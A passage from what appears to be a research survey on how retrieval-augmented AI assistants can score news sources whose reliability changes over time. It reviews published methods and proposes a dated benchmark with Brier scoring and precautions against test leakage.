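In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Three of six sources had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017. A simple majority vote would pick 2018. But the two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 and weights of 0.56 and 0.92, for a total of 1.48. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG correctly chose 2017.

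Hwang and colleagues also tested the system with nine artificial sources. Honest ones were right 90% of the time and hostile ones 10%. The table shows how often each method answered correctly.

| Hostile sources out of nine | Standard RAG | Simple majority vote | RA-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

RA-RAG could pick out two honest sources among seven hostile ones because each hostile source chose at random from nine wrong answers. The hostile sources therefore rarely agreed with one another, while the honest sources usually did. Seven websites that copied the same false story would agree every time, and the method would probably rate them as the most reliable. The researchers did not test this, because they generated each source independently.

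The formula also favours a source that answers questions no other source answers, because its answers to them win the vote and count as correct. Suppose half of 200 test questions concern local matters that only the Harwick Courier covers, and the Courier is right on 75 of the other 100. Its estimated reliability would be 175 / 200, or 0.88, when the evidence supports only 0.75. A better version would score a source only on questions that other sources also answer.

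The method did fairly well on real people's claims. The researchers took claims from two politicians and a breaking-news account on X and checked each one against the top 20 results from Google News.

| Source | Claims | Actual share true | Estimated share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 |
| Breaking-news account | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 |

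The system's verdicts on single claims were right about 95% of the time for Politician A but 80% for the news account, whose posts were so recent that few other reports covered them. A newspaper that has just changed owners would present the same difficulty.

RA-RAG's scores change only when someone reruns the estimation. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable source could suddenly start publishing falsehoods, for instance if its account is hacked, and that the system would not react in time. Even rerunning the estimation may not be enough if the test questions come from a newspaper's whole archive. If 180 questions come from before the Courier's sale, when it was right 95% of the time, and 20 come from after it, when it is right 75% of the time, the new estimate would be 0.93.

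The simplest remedy is to treat the Courier before the sale and the Courier after it as two sources. Hwang and colleagues leave the definition of a source open, so their method allows this. But 20 questions give only a rough estimate, with a margin of about 19 percentage points either way.

### A fixed score for each type of source

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes a much simpler method. The system retrieves 15 documents by similarity, multiplies each document's similarity by a fixed score for its source type, and keeps the top five.

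| Type of source | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The researchers chose these numbers by judgment. They tested the system with ten questions on a collection of 120 health documents, including ten they had written to mislead. The average share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%.

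A document counted as "relevant" if it was on topic, whether or not it was true. The result for misleading documents is therefore more informative, and it was much weaker. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and for two of the ten questions it rose from 0.20 to 0.40. With so few questions, these differences could easily be chance.

A score given to a whole type of source can't reflect a change in one source. The CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism would still get 0.90 as a government source. With a similarity of 0.80 to a parent's question, its final score would be 0.72, just above the 0.71 for a peer-reviewed study with a similarity of 0.75.

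The scores also depend on correct labels. The fake Ashland Daily Tidings would get 0.75 if the system took it for an established newspaper and 0.30 if the system recognised it as AI-generated. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that misleading documents with false labels were harder to keep out. A system could just as easily underrate a source. If it didn't recognise MSNBC's new name, it might class MS NOW as "unknown" and give it 0.35, which would put a large newsroom below the average blog.

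The system can be set to adjust its scores after each question. It adds 0.015 to a source type's score when that type was the right one for the question, and subtracts 0.025 when a document of that type was misleading. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the correct labels, which a working assistant wouldn't have. Even with those labels, lowering a score from 0.90 to 0.40 would take 20 misleading documents, and the lower score would apply to every source of that type.

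Types that never reached the top five kept their original scores. If a system scored individual newspapers this way, one with a bad reputation could keep its low score even after its articles improved, because they would rank too low to appear in the results and be reassessed. Designers could avoid this by regularly checking a few articles from low-scoring sources, without showing them to users.

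### Scoring single facts

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual facts without considering who published them. The system is for questions that require several facts in sequence, where one false fact can make the whole answer wrong. It first breaks documents into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A language model then rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10.

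When a question comes in, the system ranks the statements by

reliability = 0.4 × similarity to the question + 0.6 × credibility

A second model picks a statement from the top of the list, adds it to a chain of reasoning, and searches again using the question and the chain so far. It keeps several chains going at once and drops the less promising ones.

One test question asked which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use under a handshake deal with Walt Disney. A planted document gave the answer as Mickey Mouse. The system began its chain with a statement about the handshake deal for Donald Duck, added the year Donald Duck was created, and answered correctly.

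The table shows how often the small model Llama 3 8B gave exactly the right answer on one set of such questions, with one false document planted per question.

| Method | Exactly right |
| --- | --- |
| Standard RAG | 19.3% |
| ReliableRAG, with ideal credibility scores | 53.4% |
| ReliableRAG, with the evaluator's own scores | 40.3% |
| Leaving out documents that the evaluator scored low | 38.6% |

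For the ideal scores, the researchers gave the original Wikipedia documents a 10 and the planted ones a 1. The evaluator's mistakes therefore lowered performance by 13 percentage points. With the evaluator's scores, the reasoning chains performed less than two points better than the simpler method of leaving out suspicious documents, though they performed four to seven points better on two other sets of questions.

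The evaluator judged whole documents better than single statements. It scored a Wikipedia document above a planted one 86% of the time, but the figure for statements was only 67%, and guessing would give 50%. The planted documents also contain true statements, which may explain part of the gap.

If an evaluator ignores the publisher, buying a trusted name doesn't raise a source's score. A model trained on a lot of text about vaccines could give the CDC's new claim about autism a low score, however it rates the CDC. But Jiang and colleagues tell the evaluator to rate statements from its "internal knowledge", so it is likely to mark true reports of recent events as false.

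Suppose the model's information about the Courier still names the family that used to own it. A true statement about the new owner might have a similarity of 0.90 but a credibility of 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and would score 0.48. The outdated statement, with a similarity of 0.85 and a credibility of 0.9, would score 0.88. The system would then discard the fact that should have made it cautious. Hwang and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier system, because retrieval is meant to supply information the model lacks.

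Of these designs, RA-RAG is the best starting point for tracking a newspaper's reliability, because its scores depend on what the newspaper publishes. Scores based on the type of source could serve as a first guess for a newspaper with no record. Scores from a model's memory suit long-settled facts but not news.

### Adding dates to the score

None of these designs gives a source different scores for different periods. For a system that multiplies similarity by reliability, the change is small:

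score = similarity × the source's rating for the period when the article appeared

Suppose an outlet's rating has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4, and its article has a similarity of 0.80 to the user's question. A rival has a rating of 0.7, and its article has a similarity of 0.70.

| Article | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New article from the declined outlet, with its old rating | 0.80 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
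| The same article, with the outlet's current rating | 0.80 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Article the outlet published before its decline | 0.80 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| The rival's article | 0.70 × 0.7 | 0.49 |

When the system uses the current rating instead of the old one, the rival's article replaces the declined outlet's new article in first place. An article that the outlet actually published before its decline keeps its score of 0.72, so the system doesn't discount decades of good reporting. For an outlet that has improved from 0.4 to 0.9, the same formula raises new articles to 0.72 and leaves old ones at 0.32.

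A retrieval system that scores its sources also has to account for how quickly the answer to a question changes. A 2014 report on who runs the local hospital may have been accurate then and be wrong now, even if it has a high score.

When the system can't tell whether an article dates from before the decline, it can average the two ratings, weighted by how likely each case is. If p is the probability that the article predates the decline, its rating is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p). The article beats the rival's 0.49 only if that rating is above about 0.61, which requires p to be above 42.5%. The system therefore needs some evidence that the article predates the decline, but it doesn't have to be certain.

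### What a printed date is worth

The date on an article on an ordinary newspaper's website is good evidence of when it was published, because the paper has little reason to change it. But the new owner of a revived domain can print any date, as in TUAW's rewritten archive.

Suppose a buyer restores 100 original articles and adds 900 machine-written ones, all with dates from before the old publication closed. The dates can't separate the originals from the fakes, so p is 100/1,000, or 10%. The outlet's rating in the illustration becomes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.45. An article with a similarity of 0.80 then scores 0.36 and ranks below the rival.

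An archived copy is better evidence if the archive saved it before the sale, whatever date is printed on the page. If an archive first saved a "2010" article in 2024, the copy shows only that the page existed in 2024. If the system finds a copy with the same text saved before the sale, it can treat the article as old and apply the old rating.

### Evidence a system could fetch

A system that wants to know whether a source has changed can look in several places. All of them can mislead it.

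| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership records | Who controls the source, and since when | Holding companies can hide the real owner, and a site can name a company that has nothing to do with it |
| Domain registration history | Whether the address lapsed or changed hands | Privacy services hide names, and a buyer who acquires an address before it fully lapses may keep its original registration date |
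| Archived copies | What the site published at a given time, and when its content changed | Archives have gaps, and some site owners block them |
| Staff pages | Who does the reporting, and how many have left | The owner can invent people, steal names or leave former staff on the page |
| Corrections | Whether the source admits and fixes its errors | A site can correct trivial errors for show and ignore serious ones |
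| Dated ratings | An outside judgment of a stated period | The rater may be slow, under pressure or copying another rater |
| Independent reports | Layoffs, interference and fraud, and sometimes improvements | A report may be false or copied, and small papers get little coverage |

What a site publishes about itself is the easiest evidence to fake. The fake Tidings named Difference Media as its owner, and someone had to ask the company to learn that it owned no newspapers. An assistant can make a similar check by looking for confirmation from the other party a site names. If a newspaper names a parent company, the company's website should list the newspaper, and if a staff page names a reporter, the reporter's own profile should mention the job. Missing confirmation is a reason to look further, but not proof of fraud, because many honest small papers have out-of-date websites.

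Registration records are harder for a buyer to control, but they don't show why the registrant changed. A newspaper's address may get a new registrant because strangers bought it or because the publisher reorganised its companies. Archived copies of the site can help to distinguish the two. If a local paper announced its closure, its pages disappeared for months, and casino articles then appeared at the same address, the old rating should no longer apply. If the same reporters kept publishing throughout, the change of registrant probably means little.

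Corrections are easy to misread. A newspaper that publishes none may make few errors or refuse to admit them. A sudden increase in corrections could mean that the reporting has got worse, or that a new editor has started fixing mistakes. The assistant learns more by checking whether the newspaper corrected a few errors that other sources have documented.

A retrieval system should leave a source's rating roughly unchanged when it lacks evidence about that source. Lowering the score for every missing record would mostly penalise small and new publications.

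### Google's rules on bought reputations

Search engines faced this problem before AI assistants did, because a high place in search results is worth money. In March 2024, Google announced rules against two ways of exploiting a site's good name (Google, 2024). The first prohibits buying an expired domain and filling it with low-value content, such as casino articles on a former medical site, to benefit from its past reputation. The second prohibits outside companies from placing their pages on an established site to rank higher.

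Google's rule on expired addresses allows a new owner to use an old address for an original site that serves people first. An assistant should likewise not penalise a site merely for using an old address, but it shouldn't let the new site inherit the old one's reputation.

The rule on outside content is useful for cases like CNET, where the errors were in one part of the site. By default, Google presumes that a page is about as good as the other pages on its domain, much like a credibility prior. It can drop that presumption for a section that doesn't seem to belong. At first, the section keeps the benefit of the main site's reputation, but over time Google's systems start to rank it separately. An assistant could have scored CNET's "Money Staff" articles this way without lowering its trust in the site's phone reviews.

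Google's reviewers decide whether a section belongs to the main site by considering its design, its quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an unsigned article that links to a marketplace for CBD oil. The publication's menus don't link to the article, and the same text appears on the marketplace's site. Google would probably act against the article outside Europe. It probably wouldn't act against a news site's new cooking section by a named freelancer, provided the site takes editorial responsibility.

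In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google tightened its rule after reviewing partnerships and licensing deals. Under the new rule, a host's involvement doesn't excuse content whose purpose is to exploit the host's ranking. Google also does not take publishers' claims about how they produced the content "at face value".

In *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that publishers complained the rule caught legitimate sites, for which sponsored sections and product reviews are ordinary income. A penalty could remove such a section from search results almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

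Since 30 August, penalties that Google's reviewers impose under this rule have no longer affected results for users in the European Economic Area, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may still rank a section independently of the main site. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider, and some can then take the dispute to mediation.

The European approach seems the better model for assistants, at least in doubtful cases. Separating a section removes trust it didn't earn but lets it build its own record. A penalty also punishes the section, which does more harm if the reviewer was wrong. Publishers should also be able to challenge an assistant's score, since they may be the first to notice that the assistant has confused them with someone else.

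Google's rules would not help with the Harwick Courier, because they concern attempts to manipulate search rankings. The Courier's new owner only dismissed the reporters and kept publishing. A newspaper can become much less accurate without breaking either rule, so an assistant can't treat a high ranking on Google as evidence that a source is still reliable.

### Cost and delay

To avoid the expense of querying every source for every question, Hwang and colleagues had RA-RAG start with the most reliable source, work down the list and stop once it had found four sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and the cost of 1,000 questions from $96 to $0.83. Accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. An answer took 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for standard RAG.

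Consulting the highest-scored sources first makes outdated scores more harmful. The system consults newspapers with high old scores early, even if they have declined, and may never reach a low-scored newspaper that has improved.

Estimating the scores of 1,000 sources took almost 15 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 11,520 news sites in Lin and colleagues' merged list would take about a week, or less with more processors. The delay between updates is a bigger problem than the computing time. If a system updates its scores every three months and a newspaper becomes less reliable at a random time, the old score stays in use for a month and a half on average.

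An assistant can shorten the delay by reacting to events. A new owner, a new domain registrant or a report of mass layoffs could prompt a fresh check of that source, while the others wait for the regular update. The assistant can also store what it finds about each source and reuse it for every user, so most questions need no new lookup. Each stored record needs a date so the assistant can recheck it before it goes stale, as the model's memory does.

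While the user is waiting, the quickest check is often to look for better evidence about the claim itself. In the pressure cooker case, the regulator's notice is already in the search results, so the assistant could settle the question by opening it, without investigating who owns the Courier.

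## Training and testing trust that follows a source over time

A retrieval system can lower the Harwick Courier's score, but the model that reads the Courier's articles may still trust the name. To fix that, developers would have to change what the model learns about sources. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, standard training uses documents that aren't labeled by source, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. If a buyer kept the Courier's house style, the new articles would look much like the old newsroom's.

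### How a model learns which sources to believe

Even so, a model can learn which sources to believe. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this with invented sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases, then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about them, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources. The reliable source's definitions always matched the answers, and the unreliable source's never did.

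In a second stage, the model read only new definitions of new aliases, without answers showing which were right. It then answered questions more accurately about the aliases that the reliable source had defined. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. The model had learned from each source's record how much to absorb from that source's later statements, although the training method did not explicitly require this.

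A newspaper could earn a model's trust in the same way if its reports fit the rest of the training text. That trust can override contrary evidence. In one variation, the reliable source was right about 95% of the aliases and the unreliable one about 5%. The model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones, even though its training text also included answers that contradicted the false ones. Reports can also fit the rest of the text without being true, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could make a bad source look consistent.

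The experiments never included a source whose reliability changed partway through, as the Courier's did. Adding one would take little work. After the second stage, the researchers could have the reliable source start supplying false definitions, then count how many contradictions it takes before the model stops absorbing these definitions. One search found no direct follow-up to the study.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, so it may be stronger in today's models. But the data were artificial, and the cause is still unclear. Puzzlingly, when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with definitions from a completely new source than with those from the reliable one.

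### Labels for the source

Developers can make sources easier to tell apart by labeling each document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address before every document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well on ten standard tests as one trained in the usual way on 50% more text.

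Web addresses in the prompt also affected the finished model's accuracy. It correctly answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions when they followed the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when they followed the address of 4chan, a message board with a reputation for offensive posts.

The training gain was just as large when the researchers replaced each address with a random string. The model evidently benefited from knowing which documents belonged together, whatever the label. This is useful for sources that change, because a developer could give MSNBC and MS NOW the same string, and give the real Ashland Daily Tidings and the impostor at its address different ones. Plain web addresses would separate MSNBC from MS NOW and group the real Tidings with the impostor.

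Later studies have narrowed down which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses speed up training but that coarse quality scores and topic labels do not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer quality scores also help. However, a model given both an address and a fine quality score learned faster only at first, and ended up no better than a model without labels. Labels that help separately may not help more when combined, and the same could be true of source and date labels.

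In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also harm a model's ability to work out the context from a short prompt. Many questions to an assistant are short and unlabeled. None of these four studies measured whether a model trusted each source the right amount.

Labels could also help a model trace where its own opinions came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) added an identifier to each of 100,000 artificial documents made from invented biographies. They trained an existing model on these documents, then used a subset of them to teach it to answer questions and cite the identifier. The model also gave reasonable citations for the other documents, helped by training on extra copies with the sentences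 reordered.

If this worked on real text, an assistant could discover that its good opinion of the Courier comes from articles written in the 1990s. That is much harder than the task in the experiment, where each fact appeared in only one document, because a newspaper's reputation comes from thousands.

### Labels for the date

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) continued training Google's T5 model on news from 2010 to 2018, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text. They trained a second copy on the same news without the prefix. They then had both models complete statements for a given year, including some about who owned a company.

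The undated model tended to give the most prominent answer from the whole period. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, it named Janet Yellen, while the dated model correctly named Jerome Powell. Overall, the dated model did only modestly better. Out of 100, it scored 29.6 against the undated model's 28.1 for the training years, and 22.2 against 19.8 for 2019 and 2020. Neither model could predict changes that happened after its training text ended.

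The researchers also moved the year in the question forward from 2019 to 2029 and measured the models' confidence in the answer that had been right in 2018. Every model's confidence fell for later years. In the dated model, it fell faster for facts with several different answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts with only one. An assistant's trust in a newspaper needs to fall in a similar way, since trust in the two-state model also declines each year without news. But the experiment covered facts such as owners and football clubs, and confidence in a newspaper's accuracy might not behave the same way.

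Dates also made the model easier to update. Training only on news from 2019 made both the dated and undated versions forget earlier facts. With an equal mix of new and old text, the dated model needed 10,000 further steps to match a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, and it forgot very little about earlier years. The undated model forgot more. An assistant has to learn that the Courier is worse in 2026 without forgetting that it was good in 2015.

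A publication date can still mislead. If an article from 2026 recalls a prize the Courier won in 1994, the prefix will date the praise to 2026. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledged the general problem and found that only about 4% of the sentences in their news collection named a year from the training period.

*TiMoE* (2025) takes the separation further by training a separate part of the model, called an expert, on each period's text. For a question about a given date, it uses only the experts trained on text up to that date. This would keep the Courier's decline from affecting an answer about 2015. It helps less with a question about today, because all the experts contribute, including those trained on decades of praise for the Courier.

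### Both labels at once

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) combined source and date labels, though for other purposes. They trained a model on web pages that began with their full links, which often contain both the outlet and the date. They then gave it made-up CNN links about a US president meeting the British prime minister. The model wrote about George W. Bush when the link said 2007, Barack Obama when it said 2014 and Donald Trump when it said 2018.

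That same year, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, trained a model called Grover on articles from 5,000 news sites, with separate labels for the site, date, authors and headline. They randomly left out some labels during training so that the model could work without them. Grover could write a fake article in the style of a chosen newspaper on a chosen date, and also detect such fakes.

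Neither team tested whether the model's trust in an outlet depended on the date. Keskar and colleagues warn that their method of matching a statement to its likely source does not show whether the statement is true. *MAPLE* (2026), which labelled news with web addresses and locations, suggests testing publication date as a further label. The technique exists, but there is no sign that anyone has used it to make a model's trust track changes in a source over time.

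The two labels would have to cover both the Courier's own articles and other people's articles about it. On the Courier's own articles, they could help a model notice that those from 2026 fit other reports less well than those from 2015. On articles about the Courier, the date would show that most of the praise is old. Dating the praise is probably easier, because it doesn't require much text from after the sale.

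A developer could give a newspaper one label for its newsroom and another for each period of ownership. After a sale, the AI model could then carry over the old record and still learn about any change under the new owner. An entirely new label after every sale would be a mistake, because the AI model would treat each sold newspaper as unknown, although in the two-state model four in five are as good as before.

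### Changing a finished model

Few developers will retrain a large model because some newspapers changed owners, but they could fine-tune it on dated ratings. The data should include several ratings for each outlet, such as Wikipedia's three for CNET. Training on all three would teach the model that the right rating depends on the date.

Fine-tuning can at least improve how models treat outside information in general. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models and found that most could not effectively tell helpful information from harmful. Training on varied examples where the user, a document and the model's own knowledge might disagree significantly improved this ability.

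Teaching a model the correct ratings may not be enough, because it also has to use them. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, had models rate a news source and then measured how far that source's claim changed their answer. The models' ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.41, but the size of the change correlated with the models' own ratings at only 0.46. So even a model with perfect ratings could still treat good and bad sources much alike. Training examples should include conflicts between sources in which the model has to act on its ratings.

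Small newspapers often have no ratings to train on. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, estimate them from dated articles, without using the site's name. A language model checks each article for false claims, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. Each result then gets a weight of

1 / (years between this article and the site's newest one + 1)

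so an article from the year before the newest counts half as much. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no rules learned from examples, turns the weighted results into a rating of low, medium or high credibility.

The researchers used 25,141 articles from 300 sites and compared the results with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Weighting by date raised accuracy from 83% to 88%. In a separate test of ratings for factual reporting, it raised accuracy from 90% to 95%, correcting the ratings of CNET and other sites. On 60 sites for which every article was newer than the language model, the system's credibility ratings were right 92% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5, which rated the sites from memory. Part of that gap arises because the decision tree had learned Media Bias/Fact Check's categories from the other 240 sites.

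The weights can give recent articles too little influence or too much. If a newspaper publishes the same amount every year for 11 years, its latest year gets only a third of the total weight, so the effect of a recent sale could be hard to see. When a source has few articles, one mistake in judging a recent article can determine the rating. The site act.tv had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025, which received 71% of the weight. The language model misjudged the 2025 article, which pushed the site's rating from medium to high. Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight recent articles.

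Developers can also edit single beliefs by adjusting the model until it gives revised answers to a list of questions. This suits a fact such as who owns the Courier. Trust is harder to edit because it affects the model's response to every claim the newspaper makes, and a model that names the new owner correctly might trust the paper as much as before. If a newspaper changed hands last week, putting a dated notice in the prompt is quicker, provided the model acts on it.

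### What existing tests leave out

The closest existing test of whether these methods work is Learn2Discern, by Ashkinaze and colleagues. The researchers ask a model a question with a numerical answer, tell it that a named news outlet gave a different figure, and ask again. The outlet's figure can be the true one, or a half, a third, double or triple that. They chose 132 outlets so that popular and obscure ones appeared equally often among the reliable and the unreliable.

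A model that trusts sources sensibly should change its answer more for reliable outlets. In nearly 670,000 trials of 13 models, when two outlets of different reliability made the same claim, the models changed their answer more for the better one only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed the outlet's statement made little difference.

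Learn2Discern gives each outlet one fixed rating, taken from the list that Lin and colleagues published in 2023. If an outlet has declined since then, a model whose rating reflects the decline will lose points. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses a copy of NewsGuard's database from March 2025, and Liao and Cao note that they should tie their ratings to a dated copy. A dated copy lets other researchers repeat the work, but it still gives each outlet only one rating.

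*SourceBench* (2026) grades the sources that AI answers cite and gives top marks for freshness to pages from the last 6 to 12 months. The Courier's new article about the pressure cooker would easily meet that standard. A brief search found no benchmark that rates the same source differently for different periods.

### A test with dates

Researchers could build a test for this from existing parts. Its core would cover every combination of three conditions: whether the outlet changed, whether the article comes from before or after the change, and whether the prompt mentions the change. Each changed outlet needs an unchanged partner of similar size, subject and past reliability. For the partner, "before" and "after" refer to the same dates.

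| Outlet and article | What a good model does without a notice | What a good model does with a notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined outlet, old article | Trusts it | Still trusts it, because the decline came later |
| Declined outlet, new article | Trusts it slightly less, because time has passed | Trusts it much less |
| Unchanged outlet, old article | Trusts it | Trusts it |
| Unchanged outlet, new article | Trusts it slightly less, because time has passed | Trusts it about as much as without the notice |

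The notice about an unchanged outlet should be true but irrelevant to its reliability, such as news that it moved offices. Otherwise the test couldn't show whether the assistant was responding to an outlet's decline or merely to receiving a notice.

Suppose that with notices, a model's average confidence falls from 0.94 for old articles to 0.78 for new ones at the outlets that declined, and from 0.94 to 0.92 at the unchanged ones. The outlets' decline then accounts for 0.14 of the drop (0.16 − 0.02). Economists used the same difference-in-differences method to study takeovers. The researchers can compare this result with the drop in the outlets' accuracy, calculated the same way.

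A model could do well on these conditions by distrusting every outlet with bad news about it, so the test needs three kinds of control:

- **Recovered outlets.** Confidence in new articles should rise, and confidence in those from the bad period should stay low.
- **Harmless renamings.** When a newsroom like MSNBC's changes its name, confidence should barely move once the model learns that the staff stayed.
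- **False reports of capture.** The model reads an uncorroborated story of a collapse, like the one about the 47 newspapers, and should keep most of its trust until it finds support.

The notices need several wordings, with different reliability figures, because models react to them so differently that a test using only one figure could easily misjudge a model. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and varied the source's reliability as stated in the prompt. A Gemma model adopted 1.3% of the wrong answers when the stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% when it was 90%. For a Claude model, the figures were 2.6% and 20.3%. Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high stated reliability at similar rates. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, two models moved further towards a predictor's answer when its stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

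Invented outlets would give researchers more control. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) generates small artificial internets in which every site has an adjustable credibility score. Researchers could lower a site's score partway through its history and test whether a model then trusts it less. The standard version leaves out sites of medium credibility because models had trouble distinguishing them from the others. A test of changing reputations should include them so that it also covers slow declines.

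Researchers could create a reputation for an invented newspaper by fine-tuning a model on years of its accurate articles, along with praise for it from others. They could then announce that the newspaper had been sold. They would know exactly what training data about the newspaper the model had received and when. They would still need to test real outlets to find out whether the result holds for reputations that models acquire in ordinary training.

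### Scoring the answers

In the test, the model would estimate the probability that each claim is true. A standard way to grade these estimates is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model gives every claim in a newspaper a confidence of 0.90, and 95% of the claims are true. Each true claim adds (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.90² = 0.81, so the expected score is

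0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05

The newspaper's accuracy then falls to 70%, but the model's confidence stays at 0.90:

0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.81 = 0.25

The score is five times as high, but most of the increase isn't due to the outdated trust. A newspaper that is right 70% of the time is harder to predict, and a model that correctly lowered its confidence to 0.70 would still score 0.21. In general, when the model gives all claims the same confidence,

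expected score = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (confidence − accuracy)²

The last term is the avoidable part, and it is what the test should report for each group of outlets.

| Situation | Accuracy | Confidence | Expected score | Best attainable | Avoidable part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the decline | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| After the decline, with the old trust | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
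| After a recovery, with the old distrust | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.0475 | 0.0625 |

The avoidable part of the error is larger for the newspaper that recovered than for the case of outdated trust, even though outdated trust has the worst total score. A model that can also tell which individual claims are doubtful could beat the "best attainable" figures, which assume the same confidence for every claim.

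Researchers would need about 165 checked claims from outlets that have declined to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that still gives 0.90 from one that has moved to 0.70. They would need more if some of the errors share an origin.

### Why the test has to check claims

Comparing a model's confidence with a professional rating would be much easier, but the rating may also be out of date. Suppose a rating still implies 95% accuracy for a newspaper whose accuracy has fallen to 70%. A model that gives the newspaper's claims 0.95 confidence matches the rating exactly, and one that gives them 0.70 is off by 25 points. A test based on agreement would rank the first model higher, although its expected Brier score is 0.27 and the second's is 0.21 (lower is better).

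The same problem affects the results of Eldifrawi and colleagues. If Media Bias/Fact Check took two years to notice a decline, a system that detected it immediately would be scored as wrong for those two years. Ratings are still useful for matching outlets before a change and for checking that a test's results are plausible.

Researchers should draw the claims at random from each outlet's own articles. Checkers should compare the claims with court records, official notices and similar documents, without knowing which outlet published them. Learn2Discern instead attributes invented figures to real outlets. This works well for measuring how much an outlet's name influences a model, but it can't be used to measure how much trust the outlet deserves, because the researchers determine how often the figures are true.

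The changed outlets should come from a list of all outlets sold in a given period, not only those that famously declined. Otherwise a model could score well by assuming that every outlet gets worse after a sale.

### How test cases leak

A test case stops working once a model's training data covers the change, because the condition without a notice requires a model that has no information about it. Training text up to June 2026 probably covers the AI articles at CNET and the new management at CBS News, so only later changes are suitable for testing the newest models.

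That leaves few cases. If about 6% of outlets change hands each year, a list of 1,364 would include about 40 sales in half a year. If a fifth of those 40 newspapers decline, there would be eight to test, and researchers would need about 20 checked claims from each to reach 165. Recoveries are probably rarer still. Researchers would have to add new cases for every round and record each model's cutoff to decide which cases they can test it on.

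Publishing the test creates another leak, because later models may train on the questions and answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues reduce this risk with obscure statistics that models are unlikely to have memorised, such as the share of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. Even with obscure questions, a model could memorise which newspapers the test lists as declined, pass, and still trust the next newspaper that declines.

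Researchers should therefore keep some outlets and claims private, and block access to the test's own pages when a model can search the web. They could also compare each model's results on published and unpublished cases. A much better score on the published ones would suggest that the model had memorised them. Invented outlets are easy to replace for every round, but *The SMeL Test* reports that models occasionally suspected the information was fictional. A model that suspects this may not treat an invented newspaper as it would a real one.

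## Assistants in use, and what they should tell people

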